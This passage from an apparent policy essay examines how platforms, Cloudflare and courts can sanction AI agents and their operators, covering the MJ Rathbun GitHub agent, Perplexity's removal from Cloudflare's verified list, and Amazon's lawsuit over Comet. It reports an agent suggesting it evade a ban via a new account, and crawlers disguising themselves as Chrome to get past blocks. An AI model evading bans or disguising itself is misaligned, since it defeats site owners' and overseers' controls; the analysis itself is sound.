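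The operator could have rewritten the agent's personality file, demanded to see articles before publication or turned off the machine. The agent was clearly wrong to argue, in a GitHub comment, that its operator shouldn't take the blame because an operator can do little beyond adding a note to an agent's prompt. The operator was therefore the right person to sanction, whichever of Shambaugh's explanations is correct.

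### What would a ban have cost this operator?

There seems to be no public record of GitHub punishing the account. Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete it, so people could still see what had happened, and he asked the operator to shut the agent down. He then reported that the account was no longer active but did not say who had stopped it. One of the agent's last posts was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests that the operator shut it down.

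The agent's blog shows how it might have responded to a ban. By 12 February, a maintainer of PySCF, a chemistry project, had warned colleagues that the account belonged to an OpenClaw agent and suggested blocking it. In *Morning Later*, the agent asked its operator to decide what to do about the warning and offered one option in brackets: "close/re‑open from a different account?" (Rathbun, 2026). Shambaugh doesn't report that the operator agreed, but the agent had suggested evading a ban before it received one, and it needed only a new account to do so.

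According to the same post, it is hard to maintain trust "when maintainers see the same account name repeatedly". In Friedman and Resnick's terms, the name had become worth less than a new one. Many GitHub projects give newcomers a fair hearing, but maintainers had begun to warn one another about crabby-rathbun. These warnings protect projects from a known account, but they also give the operator a reason to abandon it.

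Under the deterrence condition, a ban would have had little force. The account was easy to detect because it hardly hid what it was, but the operator had little to lose. Their own accounts and data were separate from the agent's, so they would have lost only a username, a few contributions and the time to register again. Their gain wasn't financial, and someone running an experiment out of curiosity might even find a ban interesting.

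Keeping an agent away from personal accounts is good security practice, because an agent hijacked by a malicious web page can't leak files it has never had access to. Unfortunately, this separation also protects the operator's own account when the agent's is banned. If the agent had used the account where the operator kept years of their own work, the operator might have read its articles before it published them.

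A larger operation would be even harder to deter. Shambaugh worries about one person with a hundred agents, each gathering details about a different victim. If replacement accounts cost 1 dollar each, a hundred cost 100 dollars, and banning one leaves 99. If each account required a 20-dollar deposit, the operator would have to put down 2,000 dollars. All of it would be at risk at once if the platform could show that the accounts had the same operator, but fingerprints alone seldom prove that.

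One reader of Shambaugh's blog proposed charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each contribution. This is the entry fee from Friedman and Resnick's model and has the same drawback. It would exclude a student whose agent had found a real bug, while a well-funded company could easily pay. An agent could also avoid the fee by claiming to be a person.

### Rules that tie an agent's account to a person

GitHub's terms of service require a human to create each account, limit each person to one free account and hold the account's owner responsible for everything that happens under it. The version updated on 5 May 2026 forbids accounts registered by bots, according to the *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. A person with a free account may also control a machine account, but only for running a machine.

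GitHub's terms for corporate customers define a machine account as one registered by a person who accepts the terms on its behalf, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account, but it must do only automated work.

MJ Rathbun's account may have complied with all of these rules. If the operator registered it by hand, the rules allowed a machine to use it and made the operator responsible for the article. But the excerpted definition requires only an email address, so GitHub could hold the operator responsible without knowing who they were. The rule against extra free accounts has the same weakness, because GitHub can enforce it only against accounts it can link to each other.

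GitHub could make its bans much more effective by asking operators to link each machine account to their personal one. It could then ban both accounts for a serious violation. Honest operators would still have the security benefit of separate accounts, because the link would exist only in GitHub's records and wouldn't give the agent access to the personal account. A dishonest operator could link the machine account to an empty personal account, so GitHub would also need to give new or empty accounts fewer privileges.

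English Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval in advance for each particular task, usually after a trial, and to run the bot from a separate, labelled account. If the bot malfunctions, administrators can block it. The operator then loses an approval that took time and other editors' goodwill to obtain, and has to ask the same community to restore it. For an operator who wants to keep editing openly, that is a stronger deterrent than losing an account that took two minutes to open. The threat of losing approval doesn't deter an operator who never applied for it and runs the agent from an ordinary account.

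Reddit labels automated accounts, which helps readers judge their posts, and asks some suspicious accounts to show that a person is behind them. This check may not identify the person, and the operator could pass it and then hand the account back to the agent. Douceur's point about timing also applies, because if Reddit checks accounts one at a time and doesn't remember who passed, the same person can pass the check for every account. Each check still takes some of the operator's attention and is harder to automate than registration.

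All three approaches give the operator something to lose, but they depend on the account being recognisable as an agent's. Shambaugh argues for laws that would require agents to identify themselves, make their owners traceable, and oblige platforms to enforce both requirements. That would deal with careless operators like MJ Rathbun's, who concealed their own identity but not the fact that the account was run by an agent. It would do less about operators willing to break the rules, unless platforms checked identities before letting anyone post. Such checks would burden everyone, including people in support groups for illnesses, which Friedman and Resnick give as an example of communities that need anonymity.

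### When the platform bans the wrong person

Heavier penalties deter more operators, but they also do more harm to people who are flagged by mistake. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 980 visits by people. If each visit came from a different member and the platform took a 20-dollar deposit each time, it would wrongly collect 19,600 dollars.

Small error rates also add up. If a forum mistakes 1% of honest posts for spam and bans the author each time, a member who writes 100 honest posts has a 63% chance of losing their account, assuming the errors are independent. The most active members would be the most likely to be banned. Banning members only after several flags would help, except for members whose posts the detector always misjudges.

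Wrongful bans also weaken deterrence, because an operator weighs how much misbehaving adds to the risk of a ban. If the forum bans 30% of spammers and 1% of honest posters, spamming adds 29 percentage points to that risk, and the expected loss from spamming falls only slightly, from 6.30 dollars with no wrongful bans to 6.09. If the forum became so aggressive that it banned 25% of honest posters, spamming would add only 5 points, or 1.05 dollars, and would be profitable again despite the deposit.

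Some users report wrongful or unexplained bans. *GitHub Graveyard*, a page on a personal blog, describes an account that GitHub removed without giving a reason. A week later, the owner had heard nothing from support, and two more accounts in the same communities had been suspended. In *Appeal for Account Suspension*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says that an automated system suspended them for using OpenClaw, which they deny ever using. Both reports are one-sided, and people who deserve a ban also have reason to complain. They show what an unexplained ban is like for the person affected, but not how often platforms ban accounts wrongly.

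Another post on the same forum, *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, suggests that a ban can work. The user admits connecting OpenClaw to a Google account and says they didn't know that Google forbade it. They lost access to two of Google's AI coding tools, which they used every day, and promised not to do it again. If this is true, the ban changed the user's behaviour, but an earlier warning from Google or OpenClaw would have done the same without taking away their tools.

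A ban hurts an operator most when the account is old, paid for or used for everything else. MJ Rathbun's operator had nothing comparable to lose. People who do have such an account have usually behaved well for years, and a mistaken ban harms them far more than a ban harms a spammer with a week-old account. A platform could first suspend the agent's access, leave the person's files and purchases alone, and have a human review the evidence before taking anything that can't easily be given back.

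Agents can write a polite and plausible appeal for every account they lose, so reviewers would do better to look at what the account did than at how persuasive the appeal is. This takes a few seconds for a new account that has posted only spam. If a ten-year-old account has one afternoon of suspicious activity, the reviewer may need to ask the owner whether an agent was using it and give them a chance to turn the agent off.

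## What happens when an intermediary removes an agent from its list?

When a forum bans an agent, the agent's operator loses one account. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, can do the operator far more harm by removing the agent from its list of verified bots. Every site that relies on that list then treats the agent as unverified, even if the site never had a complaint about it.

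### Getting onto Cloudflare's list, and off it

Cloudflare calls the bots and agents on its list "Verified". Its policy page *Verified bots*, updated in July 2026, sets two conditions for them. A bot must identify itself in a way others can check, either by signing its requests or through its network addresses. It must also obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable rate and not evade the wishes of site owners.

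In August 2025 Cloudflare created a separate class for "signed agents", which users direct. The first were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and remote browsers from Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In July 2026 Cloudflare merged signed agents into the Verified list.

Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare used to let Verified bots into sites by default. Since July 2026, a Verified bot gets in where the site allows its category, such as Search or Agent, while Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. Suppose an agent visits 10,000 domains chosen at random. About 2,000 of them use Cloudflare, and if they all allow the agent's category and otherwise keep the default settings, removing the agent from the Verified list has the same effect as 2,000 separate blocks. However, the default only stops bots that Cloudflare recognises.

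An intermediary can remove a service from its list for sending traffic that doesn't match its stated purpose, sharing its listed addresses with other services, or ignoring a site's request to crawl more slowly. A service can also be removed if an attacker has taken over its addresses or if it has left a security hole unpatched. So a company that meant no harm could be removed, which is reasonable if the list is meant to protect sites rather than assign blame.

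It is less clear how a removed company gets back on the list. In *BotBase for Operators*, Laxman reports that operators called the application process a "black box", and announces a page where they can track, correct and resubmit applications. Laxman says that Cloudflare tells applicants why it rejected them, but a later edition of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* tells them to ask customer support because the dashboard doesn't show the reason. Neither document describes a warning before removal or an appeal afterwards, so a removed company would have to write to support or apply again.

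Cloudflare also plans a milder penalty. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces regular checks on whether Verified bots respect robots.txt and "429" replies, which sites send to tell a visitor to slow down. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (2026), bots that don't will drop to a lower trust band, and each customer will choose the lowest band it accepts. A bot that commits a minor offence would then lose access only to strict sites. Cloudflare had set no start date by mid-October.

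### The Perplexity case

Cloudflare's best-known removal began with customer complaints. The customers had disallowed Perplexity's two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, in robots.txt and blocked both with firewall rules, but they said Perplexity could still access their pages.

Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks worked against Perplexity's declared bots, then tested whether Perplexity could still get content from sites that blocked them. It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to forbid all bots, and blocked the declared ones. When it asked Perplexity's chatbot about these domains, the answers included details of what was on them.

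Cloudflare found that once a site refused Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses and networks changed in response to blocks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, alongside 20 to 25 million from Perplexity-User. When Cloudflare managed to block the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other websites, which is good evidence that Perplexity had been using those requests to get the details.

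Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT for comparison. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and showed it a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other visitor requested the page in its place.

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare published these findings and removed Perplexity from its verified list. It also added the disguised crawler's traits to a ready-made rule for blocking AI crawlers, which even customers on the free plan can use. The removal penalised only Perplexity's declared bots, which the customers who complained had already blocked, so it did nothing more for them. But Perplexity also lost its trusted status on all the other sites, whose owners had not complained.

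Perplexity denied the accusation. According to Dataconomy's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti bot rules* (2025), company spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch", said that its screenshots showed no content being accessed, and later said that the bot wasn't Perplexity's. The company then argued that its assistant fetches a page only when a user asks a question, and doesn't store pages in advance or train models on them. In *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*, Montti finds this a strong case.

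Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had counted somebody else's traffic. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* quotes Perplexity's other explanation, that Cloudflare had picked on one of its own customers to get publicity.

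The point about user requests weakens Cloudflare's use of the word "crawler", because every fetch in its test followed a question Cloudflare had asked. But it only addresses robots.txt. A site that blocks Perplexity-User in its firewall has also refused user-driven visits, and the argument doesn't explain why a request labelled as Chrome would follow the block.

If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic more than sixtyfold. Cloudflare says it recognised the crawler through machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't check the count, and the evidence of how often Perplexity got around blocks is weak. There is fairly strong evidence that it did get around them, because hardly anyone else had a reason to visit the test domains, and their contents somehow reached Perplexity's answers.

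Little is known about how Perplexity has behaved since then, or whether Cloudflare has put it back on the list. Cloudflare's documentation gives Perplexity-User as an example of an "AI Assistant", but that category doesn't indicate good standing. In the spring 2026 experiment with canary tokens, Seiden and colleagues linked six chatbots to visitors with an ordinary browser's user-agent string, and Perplexity was not among them. However, the sites in that experiment admitted everyone at first, so the result doesn't show how Perplexity behaves when a site refuses it.

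### Lists that anyone can publish

A site outside Cloudflare's network can't use its filters, but it could still use a list. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a common format for lists of agents that sign their requests. Two of them work for Cloudflare and one for Amazon. Each agent service would describe itself in a file called a Signature Agent Card. A simplified version of their example reads:

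```
name:              Example Bot
contact:           [email address]
user-agent string: Mozilla/5.0 ExampleBot
robots.txt rules:  User-Agent, Allow, Disallow, Content-Usage
started by:        a user's request
expected rate:     10 requests a second, at most 100
public keys:       [address of the key directory]
```

Nearly all of these fields are optional. The service supplies the information itself, and the draft doesn't require anyone to check whether the bot obeys the robots.txt rules it lists. The contact address may be the most useful field for a site with a complaint, as long as someone reads the messages sent there.

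A registry is a text file that lists the addresses of these cards. Anyone can publish one on GitHub or their own server. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* explains that site owners can pick the registries that suit their policies. Cloudflare offers its own list in this format, and a librarians' association could publish another for research crawlers.

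When a publisher removes an agent, it can notify the sites that use its list. The message contains the agent's address and the word "delete", but has no field for a reason. If a forum publishes a registry and removes an agent for spamming, a newspaper that follows the registry can't tell whether the agent spammed, lost its private key or became inactive. Inactivity is a realistic reason, since Agent Community, a critic of Cloudflare's programme, says that Cloudflare removes entries when their traffic stops and restores them when it returns.

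Someone could use the same format for a list of badly behaved agents, with a comment after each entry explaining what the agent did. People could read the comments, but software that follows the format would skip them. Neither this draft nor the one for signing requests gives a site a standard way to tell another site what an agent did or how serious it was.

The gap is understandable, because sharing opinions is much harder than sharing addresses. Sites would have to agree on what counts as misconduct, and Amazon considers agents that place orders a nuisance, while many smaller shops welcome them. Sites would also need evidence that others could check. Otherwise, a company could invent any number of sites and use them to file false complaints about a competitor's agent. Even the simpler proposal is unfinished. The version that Guerreiro and colleagues posted in May 2026 was due to expire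 on 27 November.

### What card networks could add

Visa and Mastercard are building their own programmes for shopping agents, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. Both build on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026).

To fine a company, a card network needs an enrolment contract in which the company gives its legal name and accepts penalties, because a signature alone doesn't give the network anyone to fine. Card networks already have a similar arrangement for shops. A shop accepts cards through a bank that has agreed to the network's rules, and the network can fine the bank, which may pass the cost on to the shop. If agent companies enrolled on similar terms, a network could suspend or fine them, and a company couldn't escape a fine by registering a new domain.

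Web Bot Auth doesn't require a contract of this kind, so whether Visa or Mastercard can do these things depends on their own terms. Without such terms, a card network could only stop recognising the company's key, which is roughly what Cloudflare can do. Even with such terms, the penalty would fall on the enrolled company, not the customer who gave the agent a bad instruction, and companies that never enrolled would escape it.

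### Should one company keep the gate?

A small forum couldn't have done what Cloudflare did to Perplexity in August 2025. It might have noticed some odd visits from a Chrome browser, but it couldn't have seen that the same visitor was also at tens of thousands of other domains, and losing access to one forum would hardly have affected Perplexity. Small sites also get a lot of automated traffic. According to Cloudflare figures quoted by PPC Land, automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026.

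Cloudflare can also put pressure on companies that no small publisher could bargain with. In July 2026 it said that from 15 September, sites that block AI training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because those crawlers gather pages for both search and training. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) lists four conditions Cloudflare set in August for avoiding the block, among them telling site owners which pages were made available for training and showing publicly that a refusal doesn't hurt a site's search results. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

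Critics can read the same episode differently, because three of the world's largest companies seem to have negotiated terms while a small operator has to fill in a form. Agent Community calls the programme centralised gatekeeping and objects to its minimum traffic levels. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so a home-made agent that opens 40 pages a day would not have qualified. The 2026 policy page no longer mentions a minimum. But Lee and Becker concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable".

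Removal also raises a problem of due process. In Perplexity's case, Cloudflare received the complaints, ran the tests, decided the outcome and imposed the penalty. It published its method and a comparison with ChatGPT, which is more than many platforms do when they ban an account, but no independent party considered Perplexity's claim that most of the traffic wasn't its own.

Cloudflare's business interests make this worse, because it sells paid entry and so has a reason to make unpaid entry difficult. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni promote a Cloudflare browser for agents and a service through which sites can charge them. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) also offers site owners tools to decide who gets in and to charge for access. Galilee and colleagues describe the company as a neutral layer that builds on open standards and gives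 its own products no privileged access. There is some support for this, since Cloudflare ruled in 2025 that its own remote browser did not qualify as a verified bot, although it listed the browser as a signed agent.

OpenAI will be a good test of Cloudflare's neutrality. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the language about obeying robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, for much the same reason that Perplexity had given four months earlier. An important difference from Perplexity is that OpenAI still puts its own name on these requests, but Cloudflare's policy requires Verified bots to obey robots.txt as well as identify themselves. Cloudflare (2026) is now working with OpenAI to help AI systems find content, so critics will want to see whether Cloudflare moves ChatGPT-User down a trust band if it ignores robots.txt.

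Small sites need somebody to enforce rules for them, which is a good reason to have shared lists but not to let one company investigate, judge and profit. Cloudflare could warn a company before removing it, publish its reasons each time and let an outside panel hear appeals, with an exception for urgent cases such as stolen keys. Competition from other registries would probably help less than these changes, because a company that Cloudflare has removed still needs access to the fifth of domains that use Cloudflare, even if other registries list it.

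### Who has something to lose?

Removal puts pressure on a company like Perplexity. Its customers pay for good answers, and Cloudflare's test showed that the answers got worse when Perplexity couldn't access the pages. The company can respond by changing how its bots behave. It can't easily start again under another name, because its customers know it by the old one.

But removal also gives an agent more reason to disguise itself, since it is now treated worse under its declared name than when it poses as Chrome. Cloudflare said that Perplexity's disguised requests failed its challenges. An agent that drives a real browser may do better, as most did against Cloudflare's free controls in tests by Fayolle and colleagues. The risk of another public accusation may restrain a well-known company more than the block itself does.

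Removing agents from a list doesn't affect an anonymous operator who never applied to be on it. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare's automated review of applications does nothing about traffic from bots that never apply. The review may also fail to keep out a banned operator who applies with a new bot. It checks that the bot's name doesn't overlap with an existing one and that its signature or addresses are genuine, and an operator with a new domain and a new bot could pass both checks. The new bot would also have no record of misconduct for Cloudflare to find.

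Perplexity's removal from Cloudflare's list hardly affects Comet, the Perplexity browser at the centre of the company's dispute with Amazon. Comet can pass for a customer's own Chrome browser, so it doesn't need a place on the list.

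## Can a platform take the agent's user or developer to court?

A platform that can't keep Comet out can still sue its developer, Perplexity, a company with a known name and address. A court can order a company to change its product and fine it for refusing. The hard part is finding a law that the company has broken.

### Four claims under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a platform must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. California's counterpart,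 the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), defines "access" more broadly.

A platform can also sue for breach of contract. Customers accept the platform's terms when they open an account, so the platform can hold them to a rule against agents. The developer may never have accepted those terms, in which case the platform would have to argue that the developer knowingly persuaded customers to break their contracts, a separate wrong called interference with contract.

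Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. In 2000 eBay used it to win an injunction against Bidder's Edge, a price-comparison site whose crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass unless they damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. An agent that opens a dozen pages to buy a kettle doesn't damage or impair a server, so in California this claim is more useful against heavy crawlers than against shopping agents.

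Trademark law helps only if a developer uses the shop's name or logo in a way likely to mislead customers, for example by implying that the shop is a partner. The developer could remove the logo, and its agent could keep shopping.

### From a barrier to an injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity under the two computer-access laws. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of how the dispute began. Amazon told Dmitry Shevelenko, a Perplexity executive, that agents must act openly in its shop and that Perplexity did not have permission to use Comet's agent there. Shevelenko answered that Comet was not "agentic", which contradicted Perplexity's marketing. On 19 August 2025 Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it.

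Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September, and sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October. In that letter, Amazon (2025) also complained that Perplexity, in its terms, claimed broad rights to collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon added that Comet served customers badly, for instance by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

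Amazon sued Perplexity in early November 2025, asking that it identify its agent and respect limits on what the agent does in private accounts. Amazon called Perplexity an intruder that used "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that login details stayed on customers' own computers. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity also accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier.

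On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She reasoned that customers could not give Perplexity permission that Amazon had refused. The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it before then, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. At a hearing on 11 June, one appeals judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under such an old law.

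### Who "accesses" the shop?

A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, in a decision written by Judge Milan Smith. It was the first federal appeals court ruling on agents under the CFAA. The panel asked who had made the visits rather than whether Amazon had authorised them.

The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and federal law defines that word as covering individuals, companies and other organisations, without listing software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that, however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant therefore can't be treated as the intruder, but Perplexity could still be, because a company can be a "whoever" and can use a tool.

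The panel turned to the meaning of "access" to decide whose tool it was. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case about a police officer who misused a database, the Supreme Court had read the word to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer but never contact Amazon's directly. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the panel did not consider this exchange enough, by itself, to count as entering Amazon's servers. In the panel's view, the customer had entered them with the Assistant's help.

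The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using an agent without Amazon's approval counted as unauthorised access, Amazon's customers might be committing a crime. The $5,000 threshold wouldn't protect them, because it applies to civil suits and prosecutors don't have to meet it for the basic offence.

The Californian claim failed for the same reason. That law covers entering a computer and also causing it to process data, but the section Amazon relied on still requires a person who causes the unauthorised access. Here too, the panel decided that person was the customer.

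An injunction also depends on the harm each side would suffer. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. According to Cooley, the panel thought this evidence of harm weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. It also thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choice and hold back a new technology.

The reasoning about access is the most disputable part of the decision. When a customer asks for a kettle, Perplexity's model decides which links to click, so both contribute to every visit. The panel chose between them mainly based on whose computer sends the requests. This gives developers a clear rule about where to run their software, but it has little to do with who can stop an agent from misbehaving, which in this case is mostly Perplexity.

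### Why the Facebook cases came out differently

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts on several social networks. Users gave it their Facebook passwords, and it used their accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook told it to stop, but it continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after being told to stop violates the CFAA.

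That sounds much like Amazon's complaint, since Perplexity also had its customers' consent and had received several warnings. The panel distinguished the cases because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. Power Ventures had therefore accessed Facebook itself, so the court could go on to ask whether it had permission, a question the panel did not reach in Perplexity's case.

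Facebook later sued BrandTotal, which used a browser extension to collect data on advertisements. That case seems closer to this one because an extension also runs on the user's computer. According to McCarthy, the panel distinguished both cases from this one because here the customers had done the accessing. The panel conceded that cases about older technologies "do not provide a perfect analogue".

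The rule in *Power Ventures* therefore survives, and it may apply to other agents. Cooley warns that developers take a greater risk if their agents don't use the customer's computer as a relay, or if the developer has more control over what the agent does. Meta's Muse runs in the cloud and sends requests to Amazon from Meta's systems, so Amazon could argue that Meta has accessed its servers after being told not to. By contrast, the volunteers who wrote OpenClaw neither run their users' copies nor send them instructions, so a CFAA claim against them would be even weaker than the one against Perplexity.

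This gives developers a legal reason to move their agents onto customers' computers, where sites find it hardest to recognise and block them.

### Amazon's next complaint

On 18 August, Amazon petitioned the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court denied the petition on 10 September.

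The panel had only judged whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, so the case went back to the trial court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant communicates, because the August decision depends on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

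Amazon can still try other claims. The panel declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, which includes trespass to chattels and interference with contract. It also confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can enforce its terms of service against its users.

### A supplier that lost

In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), Ticketmaster won an injunction against a software developer, even though the developer's customers operated the software. RMG supplied ticket brokers with a program that bought seats for popular concerts faster than fans could. The grounds for the injunction included copyright infringement and breach of the Ticketmaster website's terms of use.

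RMG's defeat seems to show how Amazon could win on different claims. In a comment below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether the ruling instead means that Ticketmaster should now have to pursue only the brokers. But the 2007 injunction didn't depend on the CFAA, so nothing in the August decision contradicts it. RMG also did more than hand over a program. Goldman calls the facts murky, but he understands that RMG relayed brokers' requests through a large set of its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. That looks like direct contact with Ticketmaster's servers, which Perplexity is supposed not to have had.

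Goldman expects courts to look more and more closely at what a developer does for its users, and to hold the developer responsible once it passes a limit that nobody has yet defined. Developers would then face expensive lawsuits with unpredictable results. The table shows how the four claims seem to stand for an agent like Comet.

| Claim | Against the user | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
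| CFAA and CDAFA | The user does access the site, but normally with permission | Unlikely to succeed unless the developer's own systems contact the site |
| Breach of the site's terms | Available, though seldom worth the cost | Possible if the developer accepted the terms; otherwise the site must show interference with its customers' contracts |
| Trespass to chattels | Needs harm to the site's computers | The same, so heavy traffic would help the claim |
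| Trademark | Rarely relevant | Only if the developer uses the site's name misleadingly |

### Can a shop sue its own customers?

The August decision treats customers as the people who access the site, which could expose them to the claims that Perplexity escaped. But the court in *Power Ventures* said that breaking a website's terms does not by itself create liability under the CFAA. A customer with a valid account has permission to use the site, and would probably risk liability only after Amazon had withdrawn that permission, for instance by closing the account and telling the customer not to return.

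A contract claim is simpler. Amazon's terms prohibit data mining, robots and similar tools, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*. Other platforms name agents explicitly in their terms. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has forbidden "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models, and any process that places orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission.

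Suing a customer under such a rule would rarely make sense. Suppose that each order placed through an agent costs Amazon 2 dollars in advertising revenue, because the customer never looks at the page. A customer who places ten such orders a year costs it 20 dollars, far less than a lawsuit would. Amazon would also be suing someone who buys from it. A million such orders would cost it 2 million dollars, which it would much rather claim from Perplexity in a single case.

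The terms are still useful to a platform because they justify measures that don't need a court. Amazon cited its Conditions of Use when it blocked Muse, and a platform can also close an account for breaking the rules. These measures can take effect while a lawsuit is still pending. More than a year after the barrier of August 2025, Amazon's lawsuit had not yet kept Comet out of the shop for a day.

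### Should the law help a site keep agents out?

Amazon argues that a business may choose whom it deals with, and that a disguised agent takes away that choice. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, quoted by Constantin, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Disguise also interferes with security. If somebody discovers a way to hijack an agent, a shop that can't tell which sessions the agent controls can't easily find the affected customers.

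Gruber objected to the Muse block because Amazon would accept a human assistant, and the same objection applies to this comparison. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells advertisements that are shown to people who look at its pages.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed Amazon in a brief with Mozilla and three other organisations (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The panel relied on the brief for its account of how the Assistant works. In its comment on the ruling, EFF says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully the makers of helpful tools. It advises programmers who often worry about facing such a claim, even if they only write software that other people use.

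The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a separate brief. Its main warning, set out in the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, is that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. For example, a reporter might use a program to collect prices from volunteers' accounts and check whether a shop charges some groups more than others. If a letter from the shop could make it a crime to use that program, the shop could send one to end the investigation.

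These objections are strong against the CFAA, because it can impose criminal penalties on people who have harmed nobody. They are weaker against a contract claim, where the worst outcome is usually paying for a loss that the platform has to prove. It therefore seems better to settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity under contract law and keep hacking law for people who break in. Even so, Goldman points out that if sites enforced their terms more aggressively, people could become liable for everyday browsing because they hadn't read every site's rules. Journalists could face the same problem, since a platform's terms can forbid research as well as shopping.

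### When nobody knows the operator's name

Perplexity never hid its ownership of Comet, but the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun may be anonymous. A lawsuit can sometimes reveal who the operator is, because US courts allow a plaintiff to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then request subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence.

Suppose a forum wants to find the operator behind a spamming account. It already has the email address used at sign-up and the network addresses from which the agent connected. With subpoenas, it could ask the email provider who opened the mailbox and the internet provider which subscriber was using a network address at the time. If the agent ran in a data centre, the hosting company may know who paid for the machine. These companies would not normally give the forum such details without a subpoena.

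Courts often require a plaintiff to show a genuine case before ordering anyone to name an anonymous person being sued over something they wrote, which protects honest people as well as spammers. Providers also delete their records after a while, and an operator abroad may be beyond the court's reach even if the forum learns their name. The process can easily cost thousands of dollars, which is reasonable for a campaign of fraud but absurd for one spam post. If the agent used a residential proxy, the forum could spend that money and learn only the name of an uninvolved household.

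## When does a sanction reach the model vendor?

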